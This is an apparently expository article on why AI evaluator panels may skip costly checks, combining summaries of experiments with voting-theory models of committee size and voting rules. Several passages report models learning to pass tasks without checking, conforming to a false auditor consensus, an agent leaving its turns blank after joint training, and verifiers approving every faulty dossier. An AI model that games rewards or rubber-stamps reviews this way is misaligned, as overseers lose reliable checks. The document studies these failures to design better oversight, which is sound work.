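Group size also affected the two models differently. As the number of players rose from two to ten, Opus's rate of looking fell from 90.0% to 14.7%, while Sol's stayed at 96% or above. The team reward requires every player to choose correctly, so with ten players, looking is worthwhile only if a player believes there is at least about a 98.8% chance that each other player will look. Both models' behaviour could be sensible if Sol's estimate of that chance was above the threshold and Opus's was below it. Size still hurt Sol's teams, which succeeded in only 68.9% of rounds with ten players, even though each player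 was right 96% of the time.

### Learning to succeed without checking

A principal could try to improve a model's checking by rewarding the team's results. Malenfant tried this with GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its rate of looking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The explanation is that the option with the highest visible value in Malenfant's tasks was always the unsafe one. This could be learned only from the scores of many rounds, and all three sets of instructions produced for Muse contained the rule to avoid the top option and take the second best. A player who follows the rule can answer its own question and choose correctly without looking. On the measure GEPA was optimising, that player scores 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, compared with 0.55 for one who looks.

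Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed the tasks. Muse's success fell to 12.5% when visible value no longer predicted which option was unsafe, and to zero when the least valuable option was the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of rounds on those same tasks, so they were still solvable. GEPA produced three sets of instructions for Opus, and all three reached 100% on the original tasks, so the score alone gave no warning of which would fail. With one set, Opus looked every time and stayed at 100% after the changes. With the other two, it almost never looked, and its success collapsed as Muse's had.

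Real reviews offer many chances to take the same shortcut. If a principal trains code reviewers on planted bugs and always plants them in long changes, a reviewer can get a perfect score by rejecting long changes without reading them.

Malenfant's remedy is a training method called CREDIT, which still uses GEPA to propose new instructions but scores them differently. For each task, it builds a set of "twins" that look identical to the players but differ in which options are unsafe, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all. It replays each round with and without the lookup. A lookup earns credit only if the model looks in every twin and the result in each beats the best result without looking, after subtracting the fee and the lost reward. Early stages of training cover looking, reporting and using a warning separately, so that a mistake in one doesn't hide the value of another.

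With CREDIT, Muse and Opus looked every time and succeeded in every test round, including on the changed tasks. Smaller models also improved but succeeded much less often. OLMo-7B looked 99.0% of the time, and its teams' success on the original tasks rose from 1.2% to 42.2%, but its players still often failed to pass on or use what they had found.

CREDIT also has a drawback for a principal who pays for checking. It gave Opus a reliable habit of checking but little sense of when to check. On the reversed tasks, Opus still looked every time, but replaying the rounds showed that none of its lookups improved the result enough to justify their cost. CREDIT also requires knowing the hidden facts in the training tasks. To use it for code review, a principal would need pairs of changes that look alike until the reviewer opens the right file, and would have to know which change in each pair contains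 the bug.

### Idleness or conformity?

People tend to put in less effort when they work in groups (social loafing) and are less likely to help in an emergency when other witnesses are present (the bystander effect). Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, looked for similar behaviour in 22,500 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

Each model had to find an identifier by following three linked facts through a log full of irrelevant events. The prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. The surrounding text came from three benchmarks (GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge), but the models did not attempt the benchmarks' tasks.

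The auditors existed only in the prompt, which said that a number of named models would evaluate the answer and correct any errors. Only the prompts with two, three or five auditors added that the auditors had already all agreed on the wrong identifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two models that the prompts affected.

| Model and background text | No auditors | One | Two | Five |
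|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong identifier, and its accuracy stayed at 100% with two of the background texts and about 51% with the third.

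The results do not fit well with the idea that models worked less because they expected others to catch their mistakes. If they had, one auditor should have been enough to start the decline, and five should have made it worse than two. One auditor changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. The big losses appeared with the false consensus, and in most cases accuracy was higher with five auditors than with two, although the mix of auditors also changed with their number, so this comparison is not a clean test of group size. Reversing the order in which the prompt named two auditors changed accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, which is hard to explain as saved effort because the same auditors were there to catch mistakes either way.

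Shehata and Li describe the behaviour as "cognitive loafing", but their loafing rate is the share of answers that adopted the wrong identifier, which measures agreement with the supposed majority. They also had another model score each explanation from 1 to 5 for how many of the linked facts it cited. With the SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4's average fell from 4.94 with no auditors to 3.40 with two, while its accuracy fell to 23%. Even if every correct answer scored 5, the wrong ones would have averaged 2.9. Many responses therefore cited some of the evidence but still endorsed the wrong identifier, which looks more like conformity than idleness.

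The lower score could mean that GPT-5.4 also searched less, or that it wrote less down. With the GAIA text and no auditors, it averaged 1.07 on this scale but answered every question correctly. None of the study's six measures counts tokens, time or tool use, so they don't show how much work a model did.

One result does resemble the bystander effect. With the Multi-Challenge text, telling GPT-5.4 about a single auditor cut its accuracy from 98% to 25%, even though there was no false consensus. It adopted the wrong identifier only 7% of the time, and mostly ignored the suggestion and failed to complete the task. This happened in one combination out of nine, and the data do not show why. The study provides stronger evidence that a principal should be careful about telling evaluators what others have concluded than that evaluators make less effort when others are involved.

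### When joint training makes one model lazy

A model can learn to do less work without being told a price for that work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of agents that take turns working on mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors progress, and the other carries out the steps. Both are copies of the same model with different instructions. An existing training method called ReMA rewards them for the final answer and gives every turn in the conversation the same credit.

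After this training, the second agent often left its turn blank or just summarised what the planner had written. To measure each turn's influence, the researchers blocked the model from attending to that turn and measured how much its predictions for the next turn changed. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. The trained pair scored 74.4% on 500 mathematics problems, slightly below the untrained pair's 75.0%. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6%.

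Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the credit for each conversation by its number of turns to avoid favouring long conversations. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn conversation both end in the right answer, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second, so training reinforces the short one's turns three times as strongly. Early in training, conversations with blank or trivial turns tended to be shorter, so the formula favoured them. This explanation is less convincing for wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues claim that short failures receive a lighter penalty, but dividing by fewer turns should make the penalty heavier.

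To fix this, they removed the division by the number of turns and added a reward for turns that influence the next one. They averaged this reward over similar turns in other conversations so that a particular choice of words would not distort it. They also let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded it for restarting if hiding the old work made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

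Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the repaired pair averaged 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 52.0% for the ReMA pair and 55.1% for a model trained alone. All three changes helped. On OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems, the full method scored 52.3%, compared with 47.9% when the researchers kept the division by turns, 45.3% when they left out the reward for influence, and 50.6% when they left out restarts.

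These agents were partners on a task rather than members of a panel, and a reward for influence might not suit evaluators. It could favor a reviewer who objects at random over one who reads a change carefully, finds nothing wrong and agrees with the others. But evaluators can also become idle because of how their trainers divide credit, even when the trainers never meant to penalize effort.

### Verifiers that accept everything

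The clearest example of a useless verdict comes from computer networking. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026), AI agents change router settings, and a verifier model then reads a dossier of evidence and judges whether the change worked. The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four faulty versions of each, every one with a different fault: an outdated snapshot, output attributed to a command that was not on the approved list, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw router output.

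Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times without knowing which were faulty. Both accepted all 6 sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. A simple rule-based program, written in advance to detect these four kinds of fault, accepted all the sound dossiers and rejected all the altered ones. Both models therefore scored zero on Youden's index, as would an evaluator that approved every dossier without reading it.

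These verdicts are not enough to conclude that the models skipped checking. A verifier that read every line but failed to recognise an old snapshot as a problem would produce the same verdicts, as would one that detected the old snapshot but treated its task as judging whether the routers' output looked right. The test gave the models no obvious reason to save effort. Both models might also be too weak for the task, since neither was among the strongest available in September 2026.

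A principal has to change something other than the dossier to tell these explanations apart. If the same model rejects altered dossiers when given a larger reasoning allowance or a reward for finding faults, it was capable of better work. If it still accepts them after the principal has described the exact fault to look for, it probably lacks the ability to find it. If the description alone fixes the problem, the original instructions may have been too vague. A verifier can also fail because it lacks the necessary information. In another of the networking experiments, a method that judged only the content of the evidence accepted all 27 dossiers whose evidence was stale, swapped or from the wrong router. More effort on the same content would not have helped, because the method did not check where the evidence came from or when it was collected.

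### From games to real reviews

Malenfant's results show that several leading models can weigh a stated cost of checking against a stated reward, and that some act accordingly. They are weaker evidence about what a model does in an ordinary review, where the prompt rarely mentions either. A lookup in the game is also a single short command with a cost set by the rules, whereas a real check might take twenty minutes of reading files and running tests. A model's response to the fee may therefore not predict how thoroughly it would check on a long task where no fee is mentioned.

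The incentives also differ from those of a majority panel. In the game, a player gains more from a lookup when the others look too, because a single wrong choice ruins the team's result. In the running example's panel of three, a member gains slightly less by checking when the other two check than when they guess at random, so how models coordinate in the game may not predict how they behave on a panel. Even a modest change to the same game reversed Fable's behaviour, which is another reason for caution.

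The game is probably most informative about contracts and training. A principal who tells evaluators that long reviews will reduce their score, or trains them with a token penalty, imposes something like Malenfant's fee. Malenfant cites an experiment by Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) in which models chose how much costly effort to make under different contracts. More deliberation brought the models' choices closer to the predictions of game theory. If that pattern holds more widely, models that reason longer may respond more strongly to badly designed incentives.

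A more direct test would give evaluators real work with known faults, vary the price of checking or the number of colleagues, and record the files they opened, the tests they ran and the tokens they used. None of these four studies did all of this. Malenfant varied the price and recorded the checking, but in an artificial task. Shehata and Li varied the evaluators' supposed colleagues but inferred effort from written explanations. The mathematics experiments measured influence, and the networking test recorded only verdicts. Until someone runs such a test, a principal who wants to know whether its evaluators check less under pressure will have to test them on its own work.

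## Why can adding evaluators make the decision worse?

When evaluators share a goal but decide for themselves whether to check, each added evaluator makes any one vote less likely to matter, so everyone has less reason to check. In the running example, this effect is strong enough that a panel of fifteen can do worse than one evaluator working alone. The effect is absent from Condorcet's jury theorem, where larger panels make better decisions because each member's accuracy is taken as given.

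### What one check is worth

In a panel of 2*m* + 1 members that decides by majority, a member's vote is pivotal only if the other 2*m* members split evenly, as in the earlier panel of three. In that case, checking raises the chance of a right decision from ½ to *p*, so the gain from checking is the chance of an even split multiplied by (*p* − ½).

If the others all check and err independently, any particular pattern of *m* right and *m* wrong verdicts has probability *p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^*m*. There are (2*m*)!/(*m*!)² such patterns, so the chance of an even split is the product of the two. With *p* = 0.7, this gives:

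| Panel size | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the others split evenly | 1.000 | 0.420 | 0.265 | 0.185 | 0.136 |
| Gain from checking | 0.200 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.027 |

Suppose a check costs 0.04. In a panel of five, every member is willing to check, because the gain of 0.053 exceeds the cost. In a panel of seven, a member who expects the other six to check prefers to guess, even though its check would be worth 0.259 to the panel as a whole.

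### When members check only some of the time

Checking doesn't stop altogether in a panel of seven. If nobody else checked, six coin tosses would split evenly 31% of the time, so a check would be worth 0.0625. The members can settle somewhere in between, with each checking some of the time. Economists look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which every member checks with the same probability *r* and none can do better by changing its own behaviour. For the running example, the calculation goes as follows:

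1. A member who checks with probability *r* and otherwise tosses a coin is right with probability 0.7*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*), which equals 0.5 + 0.2*r*.
2. It is wrong with probability 0.5 − 0.2*r*. Multiplying the two gives 0.25 − 0.04*r*², so the other 2*m* members split evenly with probability (2*m*)!/(*m*!)² × (0.25 − 0.04*r*²)^*m*.
3. A member is willing to leave its choice to chance only if checking and guessing are equally good. The chance of an even split times 0.2 must therefore equal the cost of 0.04, so the chance itself must be 0.2.

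For seven members, the condition is 20 × (0.25 − 0.04*r*²)³ = 0.2. The expression in brackets must be the cube root of 0.01, or 0.2154, which gives *r* = 0.93. Each member is then right 68.6% of the time and the majority 85.5% of the time. The same steps for other sizes give:

| Panel size | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each member checks | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |
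| Average number of checks | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Chance that the majority is right | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.806 | 0.755 | 0.699 | 0.626 | 0.500 |

A panel of seven is the most accurate. Nine members do worse than five, and thirteen do about as well as one evaluator who checks alone. This is partly because larger panels carry out fewer checks in total, and partly because the members who guess outvote those who check. A panel of fifteen carries out three checks on average and is right 62.6% of the time. A panel of three who all checked would be right 78.4% of the time, and a panel of fifteen who all checked would be right 95.0% of the time.

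In a panel of seventeen, nobody checks, because even if the other sixteen members all toss coins, they split evenly only 19.6% of the time, which makes a check worth 0.0393, just below its cost. When the cost is lower, checking continues in larger panels. At a cost of 0.02, everyone checks in panels of up to eleven members, and checking stops completely only when the panel reaches 65.

These figures apply to members who weigh costs and benefits as the model assumes. Evaluators that check even at a loss, as Fable 5 did in Malenfant's scripted test, would do better than the table shows. Idle members who share a default answer, instead of each guessing at random, could do worse.

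### What the collapse depends on

The calculation assumes that all members behave alike, that the principal counts idle members' votes, and that each check takes a fixed amount of effort. The first assumption matters least. Suppose the fifteen members knew in advance who would check. Four of them would check every time and the other eleven would toss coins. A fifth would not join the four, because the other fourteen votes would split evenly only 19.4% of the time. The panel would be right 66.6% of the time, still less often than one careful evaluator.

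Leaving out the idle votes helps more. Consider the case of a very large panel in which idle members abstain, a coin toss settles ties, and everyone checks with the same probability. About three members check on average, and the panel is right about 75% of the time, however many more members join. It loses accuracy because the number of checks varies by chance, and about 5% of the time nobody checks. If the members also know who will check, five can check while the rest abstain, and accuracy returns to 83.7%.

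The same panel could also settle on a single checker, with everyone else abstaining. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) points out that this can happen even when checking takes no effort. A second verdict of equal accuracy doesn't improve the decision on its own. If it agrees with the first, the decision stays the same, and if it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and both decisions are equally good. So nobody has a reason to become the second checker, although two more checks together would raise accuracy from 70% to 78.4%.

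Panel members who share a goal will readily abstain when they could only guess, because a guess would add noise to their colleagues' findings. A contractor paid per verdict has an incentive to submit one even if it is a guess, and when effort is hidden, the principal cannot tell which verdicts to discard.

### How much does an oversized panel lose?

Koriyama and Szentes reach a much more reassuring conclusion about large committees. In their model, each member decides whether to buy one signal at a fixed cost. The committee then pools the signals and makes the best decision it can from them. Members who buy no signal add neither information nor noise.

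Koriyama and Szentes prove that the best committee size is either the largest at which everyone checks or one more than that. Larger committees can have several equilibria, in which some members may check for certain, others may check with a shared probability, and the rest may never check. The worst of these equilibria becomes worse as the committee grows. Even so, they prove that every equilibrium in an oversized committee gives the population a higher total benefit, minus the cost of checking, than a committee two members smaller than the best size.

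In one of their examples, the population has 100 people, a signal costs 0.0001 and the best committee has twelve members. Any larger committee, up to the whole population, does better than a committee of ten. They conclude that choosing the size carefully may matter less than economists had thought, and that a principal who is unsure of the conditions might do best to make the committee as large as possible.

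The guarantee requires each signal to be worth less than the one before, with the proportional drop getting smaller each time. Values of 10, 5, 3 and 2 would qualify, because the ratio of each value to the previous one rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.67. Koriyama and Szentes show that the condition holds for signals of varying strength that follow a bell curve, at least when the two decisions look equally good beforehand or the signals are precise enough. They also show that it fails for signals that take only two values. In the running example, the first three signals are worth 0.2, nothing and 0.084.

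This result therefore does not justify a seventeen-member panel that votes "sound" or "faulty" by majority. It fits better when evaluators report how strong their evidence is, the principal combines those reports well, and idle members stay silent. A principal could collect such reports from many panels of language models, but an idle model can state a confidence level as easily as a verdict.

### Many cheap, weak checks

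The remaining assumption is that a check has a fixed cost. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli 2003, a draft of an article published in 2006) instead lets each voter choose how much to learn. A voter who acquires information of quality *x* is right with probability ½ + *x*, at a cost *C*(*x*). Voters keep learning until the marginal cost of accuracy equals the chance that their vote decides the election times the value of a right decision.

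As the electorate grows, that chance falls towards zero and each voter learns less. The electorate can still become more accurate, because many slightly informed votes may add up to a reliable majority. With *N* voters, right votes outnumber wrong ones by 2*Nx* on average, and this lead varies randomly by about √*N*. The majority is therefore reliable if *x*√*N* is large. As *N* grows, accuracy levels off if *x* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, approaches certainty if *x* shrinks more slowly, and approaches that of a coin toss if *x* shrinks faster.

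Which of these happens depends on the price of the first small amount of information. Martinelli works out two cases in which a right decision is worth 1:

| Cost of information | Voters | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*³ | 101 | 58.2% | 95.3% |
| *x*³ | 1,001 | 53.2% | 98.0% |
| *x*² | 101 | just over 50% | 74.2% |
| *x*² | 1,001 | just over 50% | 74.2% |

If the effort required is *x*³, a little information takes almost no effort, and the majority's accuracy tends to 100% as the electorate grows. With *x*², it levels off at about 74%. If the effort per unit of accuracy doesn't shrink to zero for small gains, nobody in a large enough electorate learns anything.

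The running example belongs to this last group. A member who checks with probability *r* gains 0.2*r* in accuracy and spends 0.04*r* in effort, so every unit of accuracy, including the first, takes 0.2 in effort. Members stop checking once the chance of an even split among idle members falls below 0.2, which happens with seventeen members.

Even in the favourable case, accuracy alone doesn't justify a large panel. With an effort cost of *x*³, one voter deciding alone would spend 0.125 in effort to learn the answer with certainty, while 1,001 voters would still be wrong 2% of the time. The larger panel does use less effort, about 0.034 in total, which is roughly a quarter of what the single voter spends.

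Evaluators of software or long documents probably can't get weak information with so little effort. Koriyama and Szentes argue that fixed costs are common, since a reader pays for a newspaper even without reading it. A language model likewise has to process a change before it can get any information from it, and the first few lines may reveal nothing about a fault deep in the file. Martinelli's result for large crowds also requires independent errors.

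### When a fixed budget pays for the work

Outcome-neutral members don't care whether their votes are pivotal, so adding members does not discourage them in the same way. But if the principal has a fixed sum to spend, a larger panel leaves less for each member. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) studies this problem for Cardano, a blockchain whose users can delegate their votes to representatives. Each representative chooses an effort *x*, which costs *ax* and makes its private signal right with probability ½ + *x*. The representatives are outcome-neutral, and their total pay cannot exceed a budget *B*.

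The paper proves that if all members make the same effort, the panel's advantage over simply choosing the more probable answer disappears as the panel grows. The argument has three steps:

1. No member takes part at a loss, so total effort cannot cost more than the budget. Total effort is therefore at most *B*/*a*.
2. If *N* members share this effort equally, each contributes at most *B*/(*aN*).
3. If everyone votes according to its signal, right votes lead wrong ones by at most 2*B*/*a* on average, however large the panel is. Random variation in the lead grows with √*N* and eventually swamps it.

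The theorem also covers members who don't vote according to their signals, because it limits how much anyone could learn from all the signals together. With an even prior and *N* = 2*n* + 1, the chance of a right decision is at most ½ + (*B*/*a*) × *s*, where *s* is the chance that 2*n* coin tosses split evenly. For large panels, *s* is about 1/√(π*n*), so making the panel four times as large roughly halves its maximum advantage over guessing. With an uneven prior, the limit starts from the probability of the more likely answer instead of ½. If 90% of software changes are sound, a very large panel could do only slightly better than a principal who approved everything.

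A budget with *B*/*a* = 1 can raise five members' accuracy to 0.7, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. The same budget spread over more members, who all vote according to their signals, gives:

| Panel size | 5 | 25 | 101 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's accuracy | 0.700 | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.501 |
| Chance that the majority is right | 0.837 | 0.657 | 0.579 | 0.525 |

Beccuti and Schneider prove that no payment rule within the budget can remove the limit, including rules that pay members for joining the winning side. They also show that with an even prior, paying members in proportion to their effort comes close to the maximum once the panel is large.

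The principal can escape the limit by concentrating the budget on a few members. If it pays only five of 101, each of the five receives a fifth of the money, and adding unpaid members does not reduce their effort. The theorem does not apply because it covers only panels whose members all work equally hard. In Beccuti and Schneider's model, voting weight is proportional to effort, so members who do nothing have no influence. Under ordinary majority voting, the principal would also have to ignore the other 96 votes. If it counted them and they were coin tosses, accuracy would fall from 83.7% to 57.9%, the same as when all 101 shared the budget.

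Concentrating the money prevents dilution, but five contractors whose effort is hidden could still take their larger fees and guess. The model avoids this problem because the voting weights reveal everyone's effort, so the principal can pay for effort directly.

The theorem also depends on cost being linear in effort. If effort *x* instead cost *ax*², and the principal could pay each member exactly its cost, a budget of *B* would fund an effort of √(*B*/(*aN*)) from each of *N* members. Each member's effort would shrink only as fast as 1/√*N*, so the panel's advantage would level off instead of vanishing. As in Martinelli's elections, large panels keep their value when the first bit of accuracy costs very little.

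### Small panels with bonuses

A principal can also pay members who already care about the decision to strengthen their incentives. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2022), in *Appointed learning for the common good*, add payments to Martinelli's model. A population chooses a committee from among its members at random, and everyone else pays the committee members according to the margin of the vote. The payments don't depend on the right answer, which may never be known, or on how any individual voted.

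In the simplest scheme, members receive a bonus only if they are unanimous. Suppose perfect accuracy has a finite cost and two members of a committee of three have achieved it. The third member's vote cannot change the decision, but a wrong vote would lose everyone the bonus. If the bonus is at least as large as the marginal cost of accuracy at the point of perfection, the third member will also learn the answer perfectly. Three members are enough, and any more would only repeat the same work. A committee of one would not respond to the bonus, because a single vote is always unanimous.

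When perfect accuracy is out of reach, Gersbach and colleagues use a bonus for any margin larger than one vote. Accuracy then approaches certainty as the committee grows, even if the committee becomes a tiny fraction of the population. Such a committee is small relative to everyone who benefits, but it may still have many members.

The bonuses can be large and do not always produce the intended result. In one example with five members, the bonus for unanimity is 4.25 per member, although a right decision is worth only 1 to each. The same bonus allows a second equilibrium, in which each member is right only about 74% of the time. A larger bonus, or penalties for narrow margins in larger committees, can rule out the second equilibrium.

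A more serious problem for panels of language models is that the scheme assumes members vote according to their signals. The paper justifies this partly by arguing that anonymous members would find it hard to collude, but models that share a default answer don't need to. If all three approve every change without reading it, they are unanimous every time and collect the bonus.

The best size is different again if the principal can verify the costs and spread them over everyone who benefits. *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* (2020), a discussion paper by Gersbach and colleagues, finds that a single member is then best if costs rise in proportion to *x*² or a lower power of *x*, while a higher power, such as *x*³, calls for more than one. Their later article *Do we need a (large) committee?* (2025) also favours small committees, and often a single person, but finds that many members may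 be best when a little information is cheap and a lot is very expensive. A principal that runs its own models would therefore use many brief reviews only if a brief review is already noticeably better than a guess.

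## Which voting rule keeps members checking?

When evaluators share the principal's goal, a voting rule has to turn their verdicts into a good decision and make checking worth each member's effort. The statistically best rule makes the best use of the verdicts, but it can give members too little reason to check, because they decide whether to check knowing how the principal will use their votes.

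Suppose a check costs 0.0372 in the running example. Under majority voting, every member of a panel of five still checks, and the panel is right 83.7% of the time. In a panel of seven, a member gains only 0.0370 by checking when the others do, slightly less than the cost. The principal can use five members, or keep seven and change the voting rule.

### Requiring more votes

The simplest change to a voting rule is to the number of votes needed. Under a threshold rule, the panel departs from the status quo, for example by approving a software change, only if at least a fixed number of members vote to do so. Majority rule is one example, and unanimity is the highest threshold. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studies which threshold is best when members are identical and each must incur a cost to get information. The paper finds that a rule close to unanimity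 can be optimal only if each member's information is accurate enough, and that this condition doesn't depend on the members' preferences or on the cost of information. *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals*, a working paper, reports the same result and adds that it also holds when members differ.

The reason is that, under unanimity, a member's vote changes the decision only if everyone else votes to approve. If all seven members of a panel check and the item is sound, the other six all approve it 11.8% of the time when accuracy is 0.7 (0.7⁶) and 73.5% of the time when accuracy is 0.95. When signals are weak, at least one of the other six usually blocks the item by mistake, so one more careful verdict rarely changes the decision.

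Higher stakes don't solve this problem. Unanimity uses the votes best only when a wrong approval is much more harmful than a wrong rejection, but not so harmful that the principal should reject everything. Within that range, the gain from checking is still proportional to the chance that all the others approve a sound item. If the two mistakes are instead equally harmful and the prior is even, majority rule is best however accurate the members are.

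Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, point out that Persico's best threshold rule is also the statistically best rule for the panel that uses it. A principal who can choose only a panel size and a threshold therefore has no reason to use a statistically worse rule. They allow a wider choice of rules, including rules that involve chance, and find that the principal can then have a reason to do so.

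### When does every member check?

Their model has three stages:

1. The principal announces the panel's size *n* and a rule. For each number *k* of "faulty" verdicts, the rule gives a probability *γ*(*k*) of rejecting the item.
2. The members decide, privately and at the same time, whether to pay *c* for a signal of accuracy *p*.
3. Each member reports "sound" or "faulty", and the principal applies the rule.

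The principal cares about the decision and ignores how much effort the members spend. A voting rule keeps all the members checking only if each does better by checking and reporting honestly than by always saying "sound" or always saying "faulty" without looking.

To write them down, let *f*(*x*) be the value of rejecting instead of approving when *x* particular members say "faulty" and the rest say "sound", weighted by the chance of that pattern. In the running example:

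*f*(*x*) = ½ × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*) − ½ × (1 − *p*)^*x* × *p*^(*n* − *x*)

If *k* of the other members say "faulty", adding one more "faulty" verdict raises the chance of rejection by *γ*(*k* + 1) − *γ*(*k*). There are C(*n* − 1, *k*) ways to choose those *k* members. Adding up over every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1 gives:

- Checking beats always saying "sound" if the sum of C(*n* − 1, *k*) × *f*(*k* + 1) × [*γ*(*k* + 1) − *γ*(*k*)] is at least *c*.
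- Checking beats always saying "faulty" if the sum of C(*n* − 1, *k*) × *f*(*k*) × [*γ*(*k*) − *γ*(*k* + 1)] is at least *c*.

Under majority rule with seven members, the chance of rejection is 0 with up to three "faulty" verdicts and 1 with four or more, so only the *k* = 3 term contributes to each sum. Both sums equal 0.0370.

Gerardi and Yariv prove that *n* members will all check under the statistically best rule exactly when the *n*th member's signal improves the best possible decision by at least *c*. If the seventh member of a panel always says "faulty" without checking, the panel rejects whenever at least three of the other six say "faulty". With an even prior, no rule for six members does better. The best decision is right 83.7% of the time with six signals, the same as with five, and 87.4% with seven. Not checking therefore lowers the panel's accuracy by 0.0370, which is less than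 the effort the seventh member avoids (*c* = 0.0372), so that member is better off not checking.

The principal can get more members to check only by making worse use of what they report. Gerardi and Yariv show that this is often worthwhile, because the loss from a few bad decisions can be smaller than the gain from another signal. If checking takes little enough effort, and more evaluators are available than would keep checking under the statistically best rule, the best design sometimes requires a decision that the reports don't support. The proof doesn't cover certain exact combinations of prior, harms and accuracy, including the running example's even prior with equal harms.

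### Letting the minority win

In the running example, the principal can keep seven members checking by letting the minority win a fraction *ε* of the votes that end 4–3. If all the others check, this changes a member's incentives as follows:

1. The other six split 3–3 with probability 0.18522. Under a plain majority, the seventh vote then settles the matter. Now a right vote gives a right decision with probability 1 − *ε* and a wrong vote with probability *ε*, so the vote's effect shrinks to 1 − 2*ε*.
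2. The other six split 4–2, one way or the other, with probability 0.38367. The seventh vote used to make no difference in this case. Now it determines whether the result is 5–2, which always stands, or 4–3, which the principal may reverse. Its effect is *ε*.
3. The gain from checking is therefore 0.2 × [0.18522 × (1 − 2*ε*) + 0.38367 × *ε*], or 0.2 × (0.18522 + 0.01323*ε*). It reaches 0.0372 when *ε* is 0.059.

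Reversing about 6% of the 4–3 votes is enough to make all seven members check. When everyone checks, the majority in a 4–3 vote is right on 22.7% of all items and wrong on 9.7%, so the reversals lower the panel's accuracy by 0.059 × 13.0, or about 0.8 percentage points. The panel is then right 86.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a panel of five. When checking takes this much effort, no rule can make every member of a panel larger than seven check.

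To keep all seven members checking, the principal must sometimes release a change that four of them rejected, as well as sometimes rejecting one that four approved. If it made only the second kind of reversal, which is safer, a member who always says "sound" would do better, relative to one who checks, than under a plain majority. The seventh member would then stop checking again.

The method also helps only in a narrow range of costs here, between 0.0370 and 0.0378. Below that range a plain majority of seven already keeps everyone checking, and above it the principal has to reverse so many votes that a plain majority of five would do better. The reversals correct a shortfall of less than 0.0002. In Malenfant's game, even the most consistent model missed the predicted switching points by 0.013 on average, so language models are unlikely to respond to differences this small.

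### Where should the mistakes go?

Gerardi and Yariv choose the distortion that adds most to the members' incentives for each unit of accuracy lost. If signals are very accurate, members are usually right and almost even votes are rare, so this means making the occasional bad decision on those votes, as in the example above.

If signals are barely strong enough to overturn the prior, the statistically best rule can be to require a unanimous vote. Suppose 80% of software changes are sound and a company has two reviewers, each with accuracy 0.7. One "faulty" verdict doesn't justify rejecting a change but two do, so the best rule rejects only when both reviewers say "faulty". If both check, this rule is right 82.6% of the time, and each reviewer's check adds 0.026 to the probability of a correct decision when the other also checks. If a reviewer needs a gain of at least 0.03 to make checking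 worth the effort, neither checks, and the company can do no better than approve everything, which is right 80% of the time.

Now suppose the company randomly rejects 3.2% of the changes that both reviewers approve. If a reviewer always says "sound", the other may agree, and the company may then reject a sound change. This risk raises the gain from checking to 0.03, so both reviewers can be willing to check, and the company is right 81.4% of the time.

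Such a rule can be odd. In the example, a single objection makes approval certain, while unanimous approval leaves some risk of rejection. The rule also doesn't guarantee checking, because if each reviewer expects the other to be idle, both still prefer to be idle.

### What if members check most of the time?

One objection to the result for the panel of seven is that it considers only members who always check or never check. Under a plain majority, the seven could instead settle into the symmetric equilibrium described earlier, in which each member sometimes guesses. At a cost of 0.0372, each would check 99.6% of the time, and the panel would be right 87.3% of the time, compared with 86.6% when votes are reversed. The principal would also never have to overrule a majority.

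Gerardi and Yariv also consider panels with members who decide at random whether to check. Members who haven't checked can report that they have no information, and the principal can take this into account. Suppose such a panel, with its reports put to the best use, does better than the best panel of members who always check. Gerardi and Yariv prove that some deliberately imperfect rule then does better still. The rule applies to one of two rare events, either that none of the members who randomise has checked or that all of them have. When the chosen event occurs, the principal occasionally makes the decision that looked worse before anyone checked. If the principal chooses the right event, members check more often, and the benefit outweighs the added mistakes.

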